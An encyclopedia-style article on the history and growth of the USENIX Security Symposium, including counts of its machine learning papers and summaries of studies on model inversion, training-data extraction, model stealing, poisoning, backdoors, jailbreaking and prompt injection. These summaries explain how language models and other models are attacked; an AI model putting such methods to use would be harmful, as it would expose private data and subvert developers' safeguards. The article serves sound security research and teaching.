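# The USENIX Security Symposium and the growth of its machine learning research

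## From a 1988 workshop to a leading security conference

The USENIX Security Symposium is a yearly academic conference on the security and privacy of computer systems and networks. Researchers present new attacks and defences, measurements of online fraud or surveillance, and studies of how people cope with security in practice. It began in 1988 as a two-day workshop about one operating system, and the 35th meeting took place in Baltimore in August 2026. Since the mid-2010s, a growing part of the programme has dealt with machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer.

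The USENIX Association, which runs the symposium, is a membership organisation of engineers, system administrators and computer scientists. It started as a users' group for UNIX, the operating system that Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few others developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1969. Salus's *Thirtieth Anniversary, USENIX Association* reports that "about 40 people from 20 institutions" attended the group's first conference, in Manhattan in June 1975. The group later took its present name after AT&T's lawyers objected to its use of the UNIX trademark.

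Security researchers, like other computer scientists, mostly publish their main results as conference papers. In most other sciences, a conference talk previews a result that is later published in a journal. A symposium paper is a full article of up to 13 two-column pages, before references and appendices, and anonymous reviewers reject most submissions. USENIX does not accept work that has already appeared elsewhere, so the proceedings are usually the first formal publication of a result. For the first of the two 2026 deadlines, USENIX took papers until 26 August 2025 and promised decisions on 4 December, a little over three months later. Journals are often much slower, which is a problem when a paper reports a flaw in software that people are using.

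### The workshops of 1988 and 1990

The first meeting, the UNIX Security Workshop, took place in Portland, Oregon, on 29 and 30 August 1988. Matt Bishop of Dartmouth College chaired it. Salus's *security workshop* (1988), sent to a USENIX mailing list three weeks earlier, gives the full programme of 23 talks and two panel discussions.

Passwords and authentication took up all of Monday morning. Lon Anderson of Enigma Logic opened with a talk on UNIX password security. Ana Maria de Alvaré of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory followed with a framework for choosing passwords, and Clifford Neuman and Jennifer Steiner of MIT spoke on authenticating unknown parties over an untrusted network. The afternoon was mainly about access controls, the rules by which an operating system decides who may read or change a file. Tuesday's talks were more practical. They covered how to give operators the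 privileges they need without giving them full control of the machine, how to secure a console, and how Eastman Kodak and Pacific Bell looked after their own sites. Rick Lindsley of Tektronix contributed to three of the 23 talks. No title mentioned machine learning, though a Stanford talk on isolating and monitoring intruders came closest to one of its later uses.

Bishop also chaired the second workshop, held in Portland again on 27 and 28 August 1990. In the call for papers, *UNIX SECURITY WORKSHOP*, Young (1990) asked for a one- or two-page summary of a problem and, if the author had one, a solution. Approaches that "looked promising but failed" were also welcome. Young wanted a "workshop" format instead of a "paper presentation" format, with a five-minute contribution from every participant. By July the plan had changed slightly. In *UNIX Security Workshop*, Carr (1990) described a mixture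 of conference and workshop, with prepared talks, at least three panels and plenty of audience discussion. The first session was again on authentication, and de Alvaré returned to explain how crackers crack passwords.

### Dates, numbers and names

The numbering shows that the meeting was not held every year after 1990. The table draws on the announcements of the two workshops, USENIX's own lists and calls, and *Past Events*, a list on the website of the research community CPS-VO.

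| Meeting | Name | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | UNIX Security Workshop | 29–30 August 1988 | Portland |
| 2nd | USENIX UNIX Security Workshop | 27–28 August 1990 | Portland |
| 4th | UNIX Security Symposium | 4–6 October 1993 | Santa Clara |
| 5th | USENIX UNIX Security Symposium | 5–7 June 1995 | Salt Lake City |
| 6th | USENIX Security Symposium | 22–25 July 1996 | San Jose |
| 7th | USENIX Security Symposium | 26–29 January 1998 | San Antonio |
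| 35th | USENIX Security Symposium | 12–14 August 2026 | Baltimore |

The symposium did not meet every year in the 1990s. The third meeting fell somewhere between August 1990 and October 1993, and there was none in 1994 or 1997. If it had met yearly from 1990 on, its fourth edition would have been in 1992, its seventh in 1995 and its 38th in 2026. From January 1998, the numbers do fit one meeting a year. The 30th, for instance, took place in 2021, during the pandemic (USENIX, 2021). Even the symposium's chairs have confused editions with years. Their message in USENIX (2017) describes the symposium as "now in its 26th year", but it was the 26th meeting, 29 years after the first.

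The event's name changed twice. "Symposium" replaced "workshop" after August 1990 and by October 1993, at either the third or the fourth meeting. The event then dropped "UNIX" from its name between June 1995 and July 1996. USENIX's historical timeline now lists the August 1988 event as the "first UNIX Security Symposium", but this is a later label. Salus's anniversary history and the programme from that summer both use "security workshop".

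### Submissions and acceptances

In 1998 a programme committee of 13 people, led by Avi Rubin of AT&T Labs, selected the papers, according to CPS-VO's *7th USENIX Security Symposium*. One of the 13, David Wagner of Berkeley, was still on the committee in 2024, with 355 colleagues. The figures below come from the programme chairs, except for the 2022 total, which is calculated from their statement that the 2023 programme was 65% larger than the previous year's record.

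| Year | Submissions | Papers in the proceedings | Acceptance rate | Programme committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | | | | 13 |
| 2017 | | | | 77 |
| 2018 | 524 | | | |
| 2022 | | about 256 | | |
| 2023 | 1,444 | 422 | 29% | 285 |
| 2024 | 2,176 | 417 | 17.6–19.1% | 356 |

USENIX Security received 524 submissions in 2018 (Enck and Felt, 2018) and roughly four times as many six years later. *Who Shares What?* (2024), a study of what academic and industry security conferences present, found that the programme doubled in size from 2019 to 2021. The industry events in the study did not show the same trend, but the other academic conferences also grew quickly, so whatever drove the growth was not specific to USENIX.

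The chairs attributed the seemingly high 29% acceptance rate in 2023 partly to two quirks of the revision rules (USENIX, 2023). Of the 422 papers, 104 were first submitted for 2022 and returned after a major revision. A new, faster revision procedure then brought many of 2023's own revised papers into the same volume. It also reduced the number of resubmissions, and therefore the total number of submissions used to calculate the rate.

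The 2024 acceptance rate is a range because 35 papers were still in revision when the chairs wrote their message for USENIX (2024). If none of them succeeded, 382 of 2,176 submissions were accepted, and if all did, 417. The proceedings also contain 417 papers, but this is a coincidence, because they include the 382 plus 35 left over from 2023. *Opening Remarks and Awards* (Balzarotti and Xu, 2024), the slides for the opening session, gives a slightly lower range of 17.3–18.9% and a total of 2,276 submissions, including 100 that broke the submission rules and never went to reviewers. These differences are small, but comparisons across years still depend on which papers the chairs counted, and the drop from 29% to under 20% is partly a result of how they counted them.

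Based on figures in the two messages, the 2023 committee wrote 5,241 reviews, about 3.6 per submission, and the 2024 committee wrote 6,688, about 3.1 per submission. The organisers had recruited enough people to keep the load per committee member nearly steady, at roughly 18 reviews in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Some of the drop in reviews per submission may reflect more papers failing in the first round, after two reviews.

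### What "top-tier" rests on

Researchers usually group USENIX Security with three other conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of research ethics in the field, treats these as "the top-four conferences" without arguing for the choice, and *Who Shares What?* uses the same four as its academic sample. This is fair evidence that the grouping is settled, though it reflects the conferences' reputation rather than the quality of any given paper.

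MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a page on a site that tracks academic deadlines, shows the symposium with the top grade in three rankings: class A in the China Computer Federation's list, A* in the Australasian CORE ranking and A1 in Brazil's Qualis system. Universities that judge staff by such lists give researchers a direct reason to submit to top-ranked conferences, so the rankings probably contribute to the symposium's growth as well as reflect its reputation.

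### How the organisers handled the growth

Up to 2018, authors could submit papers only once a year. USENIX (2018) set a single deadline of 8 February for that August's meeting. The symposium moved to several deadlines in 2019, and for the 2021 meeting USENIX took papers in June, October and February. USENIX said the change was meant to let authors submit work when it was ready while keeping committee members' load reasonable. The symposium also introduced journal-style decisions along with the extra deadlines. A paper with flaws in its presentation could get a "minor revision", and one with more serious gaps a "major revision", after which the authors could try to satisfy the same reviewers.

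Major revision became the usual route to acceptance, and three quarters of the papers in the 2023 programme had gone through one. That year the chairs also let a shepherd, a committee member who guides the authors through the required changes, approve a revised paper immediately instead of holding it for a later cycle. As a result, 56 papers from the final cycle were included in that summer's meeting. To keep the process moving, the chairs appointed the symposium's first vice co-chairs, five in all. There were six in 2024 and nine by the 2025 proceedings (USENIX, 2025).

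The organisers then reversed most of these changes. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) cut the deadlines for the 2025 symposium from three to two and confined revisions to a single cycle. The organisers abolished major revisions for 2026, and a promising paper now gets at most two weeks of shepherding for small changes. Authors with a good idea but a missing experiment are therefore worse off than they were in 2023. Reviewers benefit because they are finished with a rejected paper unless it is submitted again.

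Fitting the talks into a three-day symposium was a separate problem. At 15 minutes each, talks on 417 papers would take 104 hours. Citing rising costs and paper numbers, the organisers planned a new format for 2025. Some authors would speak for about 15 minutes and others for 30 seconds to one minute. All could show a poster in themed discussion sessions, which ran alongside the talks, and could put a longer recorded talk on the USENIX website. As of July 2026, USENIX had not decided on the format for the 2027 symposium, which would depend on the experience of that August's presenters and audience (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026).

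The 2026 rules also limit each person to seven papers per cycle. If an author's name is on nine, the chairs keep the seven with the lowest submission numbers and reject the other two, even if the co-authors of those two are well under the limit. Withdrawing one of the first seven does not make the eighth eligible. Author lists become final a week before the deadline, so a name cannot be removed after that to get under the cap. Attempts to evade the rule with a second account go to the steering committee. The cap remains in force for 2027. With two cycles, it allows each person fourteen papers a year, so it can affect only very prolific authors and their co-authors. If submissions are rising mainly because more people are writing papers, the cap will do little to slow the growth.

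### Terms

*Security of machine learning* is research on attacking or defending machine learning systems, while *machine learning as a tool* is research that uses machine learning for another security task, such as detecting malware or intrusions. For example, a paper that trains a model to detect malicious apps uses machine learning as a tool, while a paper on evading that model concerns the security of machine learning. The 2025 call for papers put both under one heading, but since 2026 the organisers have reserved "Security of ML" and "Privacy of ML" for work on the models themselves and asked authors who use machine learning as a tool to submit under the relevant security task. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Poisoning* is tampering with training data or a model, either to degrade the model or to plant a *backdoor*, which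 is behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *Model extraction* is reconstructing a model, or a close copy, from its answers to queries. *Machine learning privacy* is the study of what a trained model reveals about its training data and how to limit it. The next two terms mostly concern large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. A *prompt injection* is text hidden in material that a model processes, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A *threat model* describes the attacker's identity, knowledge, capabilities and goals. *Artifacts* are the code, data and other material needed to check a paper's results. *Desk rejection* is rejection by the programme chairs without full review. Under the 2026 rules, it is a possible penalty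 for, among other things, papers that attempt prompt injections on the reviewing process.

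## How much of the programme is about machine learning

Sessions named for machine learning, artificial intelligence (AI) or large language models held 100 of the symposium's 438 papers (22.8%) in 2025, up from 6 of 100 in 2018. Their share nearly quadrupled in seven years, while the programme grew more than fourfold.

### The counting rule and the totals

Those figures include every paper whose session title names machine learning, AI, neural networks or language models, whatever the paper is about. They also include the papers in "Attacks on Systems That Learn", a session from 2018. The count is easy to repeat because it uses the organisers' own grouping and doesn't require judging individual papers.

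The broad rule also counts papers from all the other sessions if their own titles name machine learning or AI, a branch such as deep learning, or a type of model such as a neural network. This rule requires some judgement, so another reader might count one or two papers more or fewer in a given year. Neither rule counts keynotes or invited talks.

The table applies both rules to three contents lists from dblp, an online bibliography of computer science: *27th USENIX Security Symposium 2018* (2018), *30th USENIX Security Symposium 2021* (2021) and *34th USENIX Security Symposium 2025* (2025).

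| Year | Machine learning sessions | Papers, narrow rule | Share | Papers, broad rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 of 28 | 6 of 100 | 6.0% | 9 of 100 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 4 of 36 | 28 of 246 | 11.4% | 39 of 246 | 15.9% |
| 2025 | 11 of 49 | 100 of 438 | 22.8% | 126 of 438 | 28.8% |

The table omits 2016, 2023 and 2026, for which there is no full count. The contents list in USENIX (2016) has 68 papers before the closing session on privacy, three of them in the only session named for machine learning. The closing session had at least one paper, so those three were at most just over 4% of the programme (3 of 69).

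The choice of rule affects the level much more than the trend. Depending on the rule, machine learning made up between 23% and 29% of the 2025 programme, three to four times its share in 2018.

Most of the symposium's growth came from outside machine learning. The programme grew by 338 papers between 2018 and 2025, and machine learning sessions accounted for 94 of them, or 28%. Under the broad rule, the figure is 117, about a third. Without the machine learning sessions, the symposium would still have grown 3.6-fold, from 94 papers to 338. Machine learning's share of the growth was larger between 2021 and 2025, when its sessions accounted for 72 of the 192 added papers, or 37.5%.

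These figures are all shares of published papers. Without submission figures by topic, it is impossible to tell whether reviewers accepted machine learning papers at a higher or lower rate than others, or whether machine learning's share of submissions rose faster than its share of the programme.

Almost all of the increase since 2021 is in sessions named for large language models. There were five of these in 2025, with 45 papers, or 10.3% of the programme. The other six machine learning sessions held 55 papers, or 12.6%, slightly more than the 11.4% in all four machine learning sessions in 2021. Only one of the 246 titles in 2021 contained the words "large language models". That paper, "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", was in a general session on machine learning privacy because there was no other obvious place for it. The later papers probably came both from newcomers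 and from researchers who had previously worked on other kinds of model, but the counts can't show this.

### How the session titles changed

The 2016 session was called "Machine Learning and Data Retrieval Systems". One of its three papers was about model extraction, and another was about training a model on several parties' data without exposing that data. The third, "Thoth", was about enforcing data-use policies in retrieval systems and had nothing to do with machine learning. The organisers apparently had too few machine learning papers to fill the session.

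Other sessions that year also included related work. The session on passwords had a paper that used neural networks to estimate how easily an attacker could guess a password. "Hidden Voice Commands", about attacks on speech recognition, was under "Cyber-Physical Systems", meaning computers that sense or control things in the physical world.

By 2018 there were two sessions. "Attacks on Systems That Learn" had two papers, and both fit the title. "Neural Networks" had four papers with little in common except the technology:

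- a method for formally checking a network's behaviour
- a way to watermark a network so that its owner can prove ownership
- a translation system that disguises an author's traits, such as age or gender
- a cryptographic protocol for running a network on private data

The third of these uses machine learning to protect writers. The 2018 session title "Neural Networks" described the kind of software involved but not the security problem, much as the title "Databases" would have.

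In 2021 the four machine learning sessions were divided by problem, with seven papers each: "Machine Learning: Backdoor and Poisoning", "Machine Learning: Adversarial Examples and Model Extraction", "Machine Learning: Privacy Issues" and "Adversarial Machine Learning: Defenses". These are close to the categories that researchers in the area use. The divisions were not strict. "Demon in the Variant", a method for detecting backdoors, was in the backdoor session, while "T-Miner", a defence against the same kind of attack on text classifiers, was under defences.

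In 2023 the sessions were shorter, with four or five papers each, and some had more playful names. dblp's *32nd USENIX Security Symposium 2023* (2023) lists sessions called "Adversarial ML beyond ML", "ML Applications to Malware", "Generative AI" and "Deep Thoughts on Deep Learning". It also lists "Poisoning" and "Adversarial Patches and Images", which would not count under the narrow rule because neither name mentions machine learning. A narrow count for 2023 would therefore be too low compared with the other years, even if it covered the complete programme.

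The two kinds of research can be hard to separate. In the session "ML Applications to Malware", three of the five papers are about evading learned detectors or hardening them against evasion, which is research on the security of machine learning. Another fits the session's title, which suggests machine learning as a tool, and is about keeping a malware detector up to date.

The 2025 organisers grouped the papers mainly by type of model and then numbered the sessions. The first two were "LLM Security and Attacks" (LLM means large language model) and "ML and AI Security 1: Images", each with nine papers (USENIX, 2025). The language model sessions continued with "LLM Privacy", "LLM Security 2: Jailbreaking and Prompt Stealing", "LLM Security 3" and "Vulnerabilities in LLMs: Privacy, Safety, and Defense". The more general series had four sessions on security and two on privacy. The second security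 session in the general series had no subtitle, but six of its nine papers were about speech or audio. The third combined backdoors and poisoning, which had their own session in 2021, with "unlearning", the removal of particular training data's influence from a finished model.

For 2026 the organisers changed the name again, to "Security of ML". The first session in the series, on the opening morning, had eight papers, all with titles about backdoors or poisoning. Three of the titles mention large language models, so at least some language model work was back among the general machine learning papers. Anyone who compared 2025 and 2026 by counting sessions with "LLM" in the title could wrongly conclude that interest in the subject had fallen.

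### Why two counts of the same programme can differ

Five papers from 2025 show what each rule picks up. The last column shows whether the model itself is what someone attacks or defends.

| Paper | Session | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Model attacked or defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refusal Is Not an Option" | LLM Security and Attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Tady" | Software Security 1 | No | Yes | No |
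| "Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem" | Social Issues and Usable Security and Privacy | No | Yes | No |
| "BarraCUDA" | Hardware Security 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Automated TTP Extraction from CTI Reports" | ML and AI Security 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Refusal Is Not an Option" is about removing a language model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it belongs in any count of machine learning papers. "Tady" is a disassembler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable machine instructions, and it happens to use a neural network to do so. The nudification paper studies apps that use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. It concerns harm to those people rather than attacks on the model.

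The other two papers are in unexpected sessions. "BarraCUDA" is about recovering a neural network's internal values from the chip that runs it. This is model extraction, but it appeared with other hardware attacks because of its method. The paper on "TTP extraction" reviews tools that pull descriptions of attackers' methods out of written threat reports, an example of machine learning as a tool. It may have been put in a machine learning session partly because there was room. That year, 44 of the 49 sessions had exactly nine papers, so the organisers were evidently filling sessions to a fixed size.

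The broad rule brings in 26 papers from outside the 2025 machine learning sessions. Judging by their titles, 15 use machine learning as a tool, 7 are about protecting or attacking models or the data used with them, and 4 are about people's use or misuse of AI, or only mention it. One of these last four has "ML/AI" in its title only because it is about collusion in the assignment of reviewers at machine learning conferences.

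Counting strictly by subject would mean adding the 7 papers about models to the 100 in the machine learning sessions. It would also mean removing the review of threat-report tools, a paper on solving CAPTCHAs with an AI agent, and several papers about harm done with AI systems rather than to them. The total would probably still be close to 100.

Even the broad rule misses some work. "CommanderSong", from 2018, hides commands to a speech recognition system inside songs, but the only hint in its title is "adversarial voice recognition", and its session was "Security Impacting the Physical World". Papers that use machine learning as a tool are even easier to miss, because many security researchers treat a trained classifier as ordinary equipment and leave it out of the title. "FANCI", also from 2018, uses a trained classifier to spot malware from its failed domain lookups, but its title refers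 only to "automated" classification.

The titles suggest that research using machine learning as a tool has kept nearly the same share of the programme. Outside the machine learning sessions, 3 titles indicated such use in 2018 (3.0% of the programme), 8 in 2021 (3.3%) and 15 in 2025 (3.4%). The rise in machine learning's overall share therefore seems to come mostly from research on the models themselves. This fits the field's history, since researchers were already applying machine learning to malware and intrusion detection well before the symposium had a session on it.

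The tools did change. Of the 15 titles from 2025, 9 name large language models, while none from the two earlier years do. These papers use the models for tasks such as repairing vulnerable code, guessing passwords, checking privacy policies and generating test inputs for software. If this continues, language models may soon be too common to mention in a title, and counts based on titles will become less useful.

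### The topic lists in the calls for papers

Machine learning had its own heading in the symposium's topic list by the 2025 call at the latest, nine years after the 2016 session. The 2026 call split that heading into "Security of ML" and "Privacy of ML".

The symposium can accept papers on topics that have no heading of their own. USENIX describes the 2026 list as "not meant to be exhaustive" and asks for a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. The date a heading was added is therefore a poor guide to when research on that topic began to appear. It mostly shows when the organisers found it useful to sort submissions that way.

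The split affects comparisons from 2026 onwards because the new headings leave out machine learning as a tool. If the sessions follow these headings, a paper like the review of threat-report tools should no longer appear among the machine learning papers, and the narrow rule will come closer to measuring only the security and privacy of machine learning. A small drop in the share after 2025 could then come from the new sorting rather than a change in what researchers were working on.

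### Whether other conferences show the same pattern

Other leading security conferences also hold numbered sessions on machine learning. dblp lists a session called "ML and AI I" in the NDSS programme for 2023, with papers on backdoors and on making models robust to altered inputs. The numbering implies at least one more such session. dblp's *32nd CCS 2025* (2025) lists a session called "LLMs and Web Security #1".

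It is harder to say whether machine learning's share grew as quickly elsewhere, because there are no comparable counts for these conferences. Applying the narrow rule to them would be risky. The CCS session title combines two subjects, so any ordinary web security paper in that session would count as machine learning. The NDSS Symposium (2026) reports 265 accepted papers for its 2026 meeting, but not how many are about machine learning. The first two titles in its alphabetical list are about jailbreaks and about machine learning for analysing compiled programs, two kinds of paper that a proper count would have to separate.

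## What the main machine learning papers did and found

At the 1998 symposium, Wenke Lee and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University showed how to use data mining to detect intrusions from records of program and network activity, an early use of machine learning as a security tool. The papers that began the newer lines of work study risks to the trained model itself, and one of the earliest was about a medicine.

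### Inferring a patient's genes from a dosing model

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues asked whether a published formula for dosing a drug could reveal patients' genes. The paper won a Best Paper award at that year's symposium.

The drug was warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so medical researchers publish models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and other details. The team trained a linear regression model of this kind on 2,644 patients from an international database and kept another 853 for testing.

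Their attack, which they called model inversion, works backwards from a patient's dose to guess the patient's gene variant. The attacker has the model and knows the patient's actual dose, some background details, how common each attribute is and how large the model's errors usually are. For each possible variant, the attacker tries every combination of the remaining unknowns and computes the dose the model would predict. A combination gets more weight if it is common and if its predicted dose is close to the real one. The attacker guesses the variant with the most total weight.

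For VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant was right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about five percentage points less than a model trained specifically to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than the 75% that guessing achieved.

The attacker needs to know the patient's dose, which is usually in a medical record. The attack was only about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of what it revealed came from the biological link between gene and dose. Any accurate model of that link will allow some of the same guessing.

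The team then tried differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1, the attack beat guessing by only about five points on VKORC1. But in simulated 90-day clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk from giving every patient the same starting dose. A fixed dose reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so at those settings it would have been better than the model for both privacy and patients' health.

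### Measuring what a model memorises

In *The Secret Sharer*, presented at the 2019 symposium, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied a more direct kind of leak. They examined whether models that predict text memorise rare strings in their training data, such as credit card numbers.

Their method was to plant a made-up secret, which they called a canary, and look for it after training. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. The tester ranks them all by how probable the trained model makes each one, then computes:

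exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

If the true number comes first in the list, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. If it comes thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits, and if it comes in the middle, 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses that an attacker with access to the model would need.

In a small network trained on five megabytes of financial news, the canary ranked as the most probable sequence. The second most probable differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. A casual user would still have been unlikely to find the secret, because it began with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0. The team wrote a search algorithm that followed the most promising partial strings, and it recovered a canary of this kind in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

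Carlini and colleagues found that exposure rose early in training and peaked when the model performed best on new data. Such leaks therefore did not require overtraining, the cause researchers had often blamed, in which a model trains for so long that it gets worse on new data. Three standard techniques for reducing overfitting also failed to prevent extraction of the canary.

Canaries are artificial, so the team also trained models on emails from the energy company Enron, which contained real social security and credit card numbers. They recovered three of the ten secrets they tested. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests words to people writing emails, was trained on over a billion sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, too little for extraction. The risk evidently depends on how often a secret appears relative to the rest of the training data.

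Differential privacy also worked much better here than it had for warfarin. It cut the canary's exposure from 31 bits to about 3 or less, even with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless (ε of a billion). The best private model's error was at most 10% higher, though training took 10 to 100 times as long. A little noise can hide a canary because it sits in a single record, but the link between VKORC1 and warfarin dose appears across thousands of records, so hiding it takes enough noise to damage the model.

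### Extracting real text from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a paper in the 2021 programme, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for secrets that nobody had planted in the training data. They studied GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 showed little overfitting, and the prevailing view was that such models copied very little of their training data.

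The attacker in this study can query the model and see the probabilities it assigns to text, but can't look inside it. The team generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 with each of three methods, then searched them for memorised text. Picking the samples with the highest probability worked poorly, because GPT-2 also assigned high probability to repetition such as "I love you. I love you". The team got better results by looking for text that was much more predictable by GPT-2's probabilities than by some other measure. One such measure was how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text, which helped screen out repetition because it compresses much more than something like a stranger's phone number.

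"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) tested whether GPT-2 would reproduce text memorised from its training data. It selected 1,800 candidate passages from the model's output, searched for them online and confirmed matches with OpenAI. It found that 604 were memorised, including 46 that contained names of individuals outside the news and 16 that contained private individuals' contact details. The best configuration prompted GPT-2 with snippets of web text and ranked the output using the compression program zlib, and 67 of its 100 candidates were memorised. Some of the extracted strings had appeared in only one training document. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones.

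All of this text was already public, which is partly why the team chose GPT-2. The attack collects whatever the model produces and can't be aimed at a chosen person. The 604 memorised examples were found among only 1,800 hand-checked candidates, so they give little indication of how much GPT-2 had memorised in total. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported 165,628 distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from the same model. The two figures use different units, since one long passage can contain many such sequences, but the original study had clearly found only a small part of the total.

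Later privacy work at the symposium has often addressed the easier problem of determining whether a particular text was in the training data. These attacks have typically required training hundreds of comparison models. USENIX's list of 2026 papers includes one by Yuntao Du and colleagues that gets better results with less than 5% of the computation by training a few models to imitate the target. Another applies this kind of attack to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because it takes little computation to train from scratch and its training data usually resembles the model's.

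### Copying a model through its answers

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied companies that let customers train a model online and charge other people to use it. These services kept the model secret but returned precise probabilities with each answer. For some models, those probabilities can be used to reconstruct the model.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes. With two input features, x₁ and x₂, it computes the probability p of the first class from three hidden numbers:

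log(p/(1−p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Every answer is one equation with three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | log(p/(1−p)) | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can compute its outputs without paying for another query. For the input (1, 1), for example, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.818. The price of the copy depends only on the number of queries, which is the number of features plus one, however much data or money went into training the model. In the team's tests on two-class models, the attack took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time.

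Tramèr and colleagues also attacked live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. BigML offered decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice tests. The equations don't apply to trees, but the exact confidence value often identified the path an input had taken through the tree. The team reconstructed one tree with 1,150 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

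The obvious defence is to return only the label. In the example above, the attacker would learn that (0, 0) is in the first class and (0, 1) in the second, so the boundary must lie between them. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining gap would locate it at (0, 0.5). A second boundary point would fix the whole line. The attacker could then reproduce every label but not the probabilities, because doubling w₁, w₂ and b changes the probabilities without moving the line.

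Returning only labels thus makes copying slower without preventing it:

| Type of model | Average queries with probabilities | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

For models with two classes, a different method needed only 827 queries, each returning just a label, to match the original on over 99% of inputs. The neural networks had only 20 units in their hidden layer, but the team still doubted that copying them from labels would save an attacker money. Rounding the probabilities did little to protect logistic regression. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect, and at two places the attack still did far better than with labels alone.

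Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed for a privacy attack. An earlier model inversion attack on a face recognition model needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. Copying the model first and attacking the copy took about 41,000 queries.

The 2016 attack worked best on small models behind online services that returned detailed results. Later work has also looked at models that run on a customer's own device. NeuroScope, among the 2025 papers on USENIX's list, reconstructs a compiled neural network's design by observing it as it runs. The "BarraCUDA" attack, from the same year, targets chips. Limiting what an online service returns does not protect against either method.

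### What an attacker must know and control

"Hidden Voice Commands", by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2016), applied evasion attacks to speech recognition. The team made sounds that phones accepted as spoken commands. Listeners found the commands hard to understand when the team could only test sounds against the recogniser and observe the result, and could not understand them at all when the team knew the recogniser's internal workings. The team also built a detector that caught the attacks with 99.8% accuracy.

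That gap between two levels of knowledge was the subject of Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. Researchers usually called an attack "white-box" if the attacker knew everything about the model and "black-box" otherwise, but they used the second term inconsistently. In one paper a black-box attacker knew every feature the model used, while in another the attacker had only the raw data. FAIL replaces the two labels with four questions:

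- **Features:** which of the properties that the model examines does the attacker know?
- **Algorithm:** how much does the attacker know about the learning method and the finished model?
- **Instances:** how much of the training data does the attacker have?
- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker change?

One label is too coarse for a system such as a commercial malware detector. Its design may be public while its training data is private, and it may combine features that anyone can compute with a secret reputation score that the attacker cannot alter.

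The team used the scheme to design a poisoning attack called StingRay, which makes a model misclassify one chosen item. The attacker can add training examples but can't decide how the victim labels them. StingRay therefore starts from real examples that already have the desired label and makes them slightly more like the target. It worked on an image classifier, an Android malware detector, a predictor of software exploits and a predictor of data breaches. It also got past existing defences. One of these rejected any training example that noticeably hurt the model's accuracy, but the poisoned examples did little harm individually.

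Suciu and colleagues then tested an earlier evasion attack under the same restrictions and found it less effective than its reputation suggested. These more realistic assumptions had made the other threat look more serious. The systems were partly reconstructions because not all of the originals were available.

By 2026, research on poisoning also covered the files people use to share finished models. One paper in the published programme found 22 ways that common machine learning software could load a model file in pickle, an unsafe format. Existing scanners missed 19 of them. An attacker who gets such a file past a scanner can run code on the victim's computer without having to influence what a model learns.

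### Prompt injection and backdoors in language models

Applications built on large language models usually put the developer's instructions and outside material, such as an email or web page, into one stream of text. Early reports of prompt injection were mostly individual demonstrations. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the 2024 symposium, gave a general definition in which an attacker inserts an instruction or data into an application's input so that the application produces the result the attacker wants. This is slightly broader than the usual idea of a hidden command because it includes data.

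The definition covered the known attacks as special cases, and the team combined several of them into a new attack. They tested 5 attacks and 10 defences on 10 models and 7 tasks, and released the test platform, which let other researchers compare defences under the same conditions.

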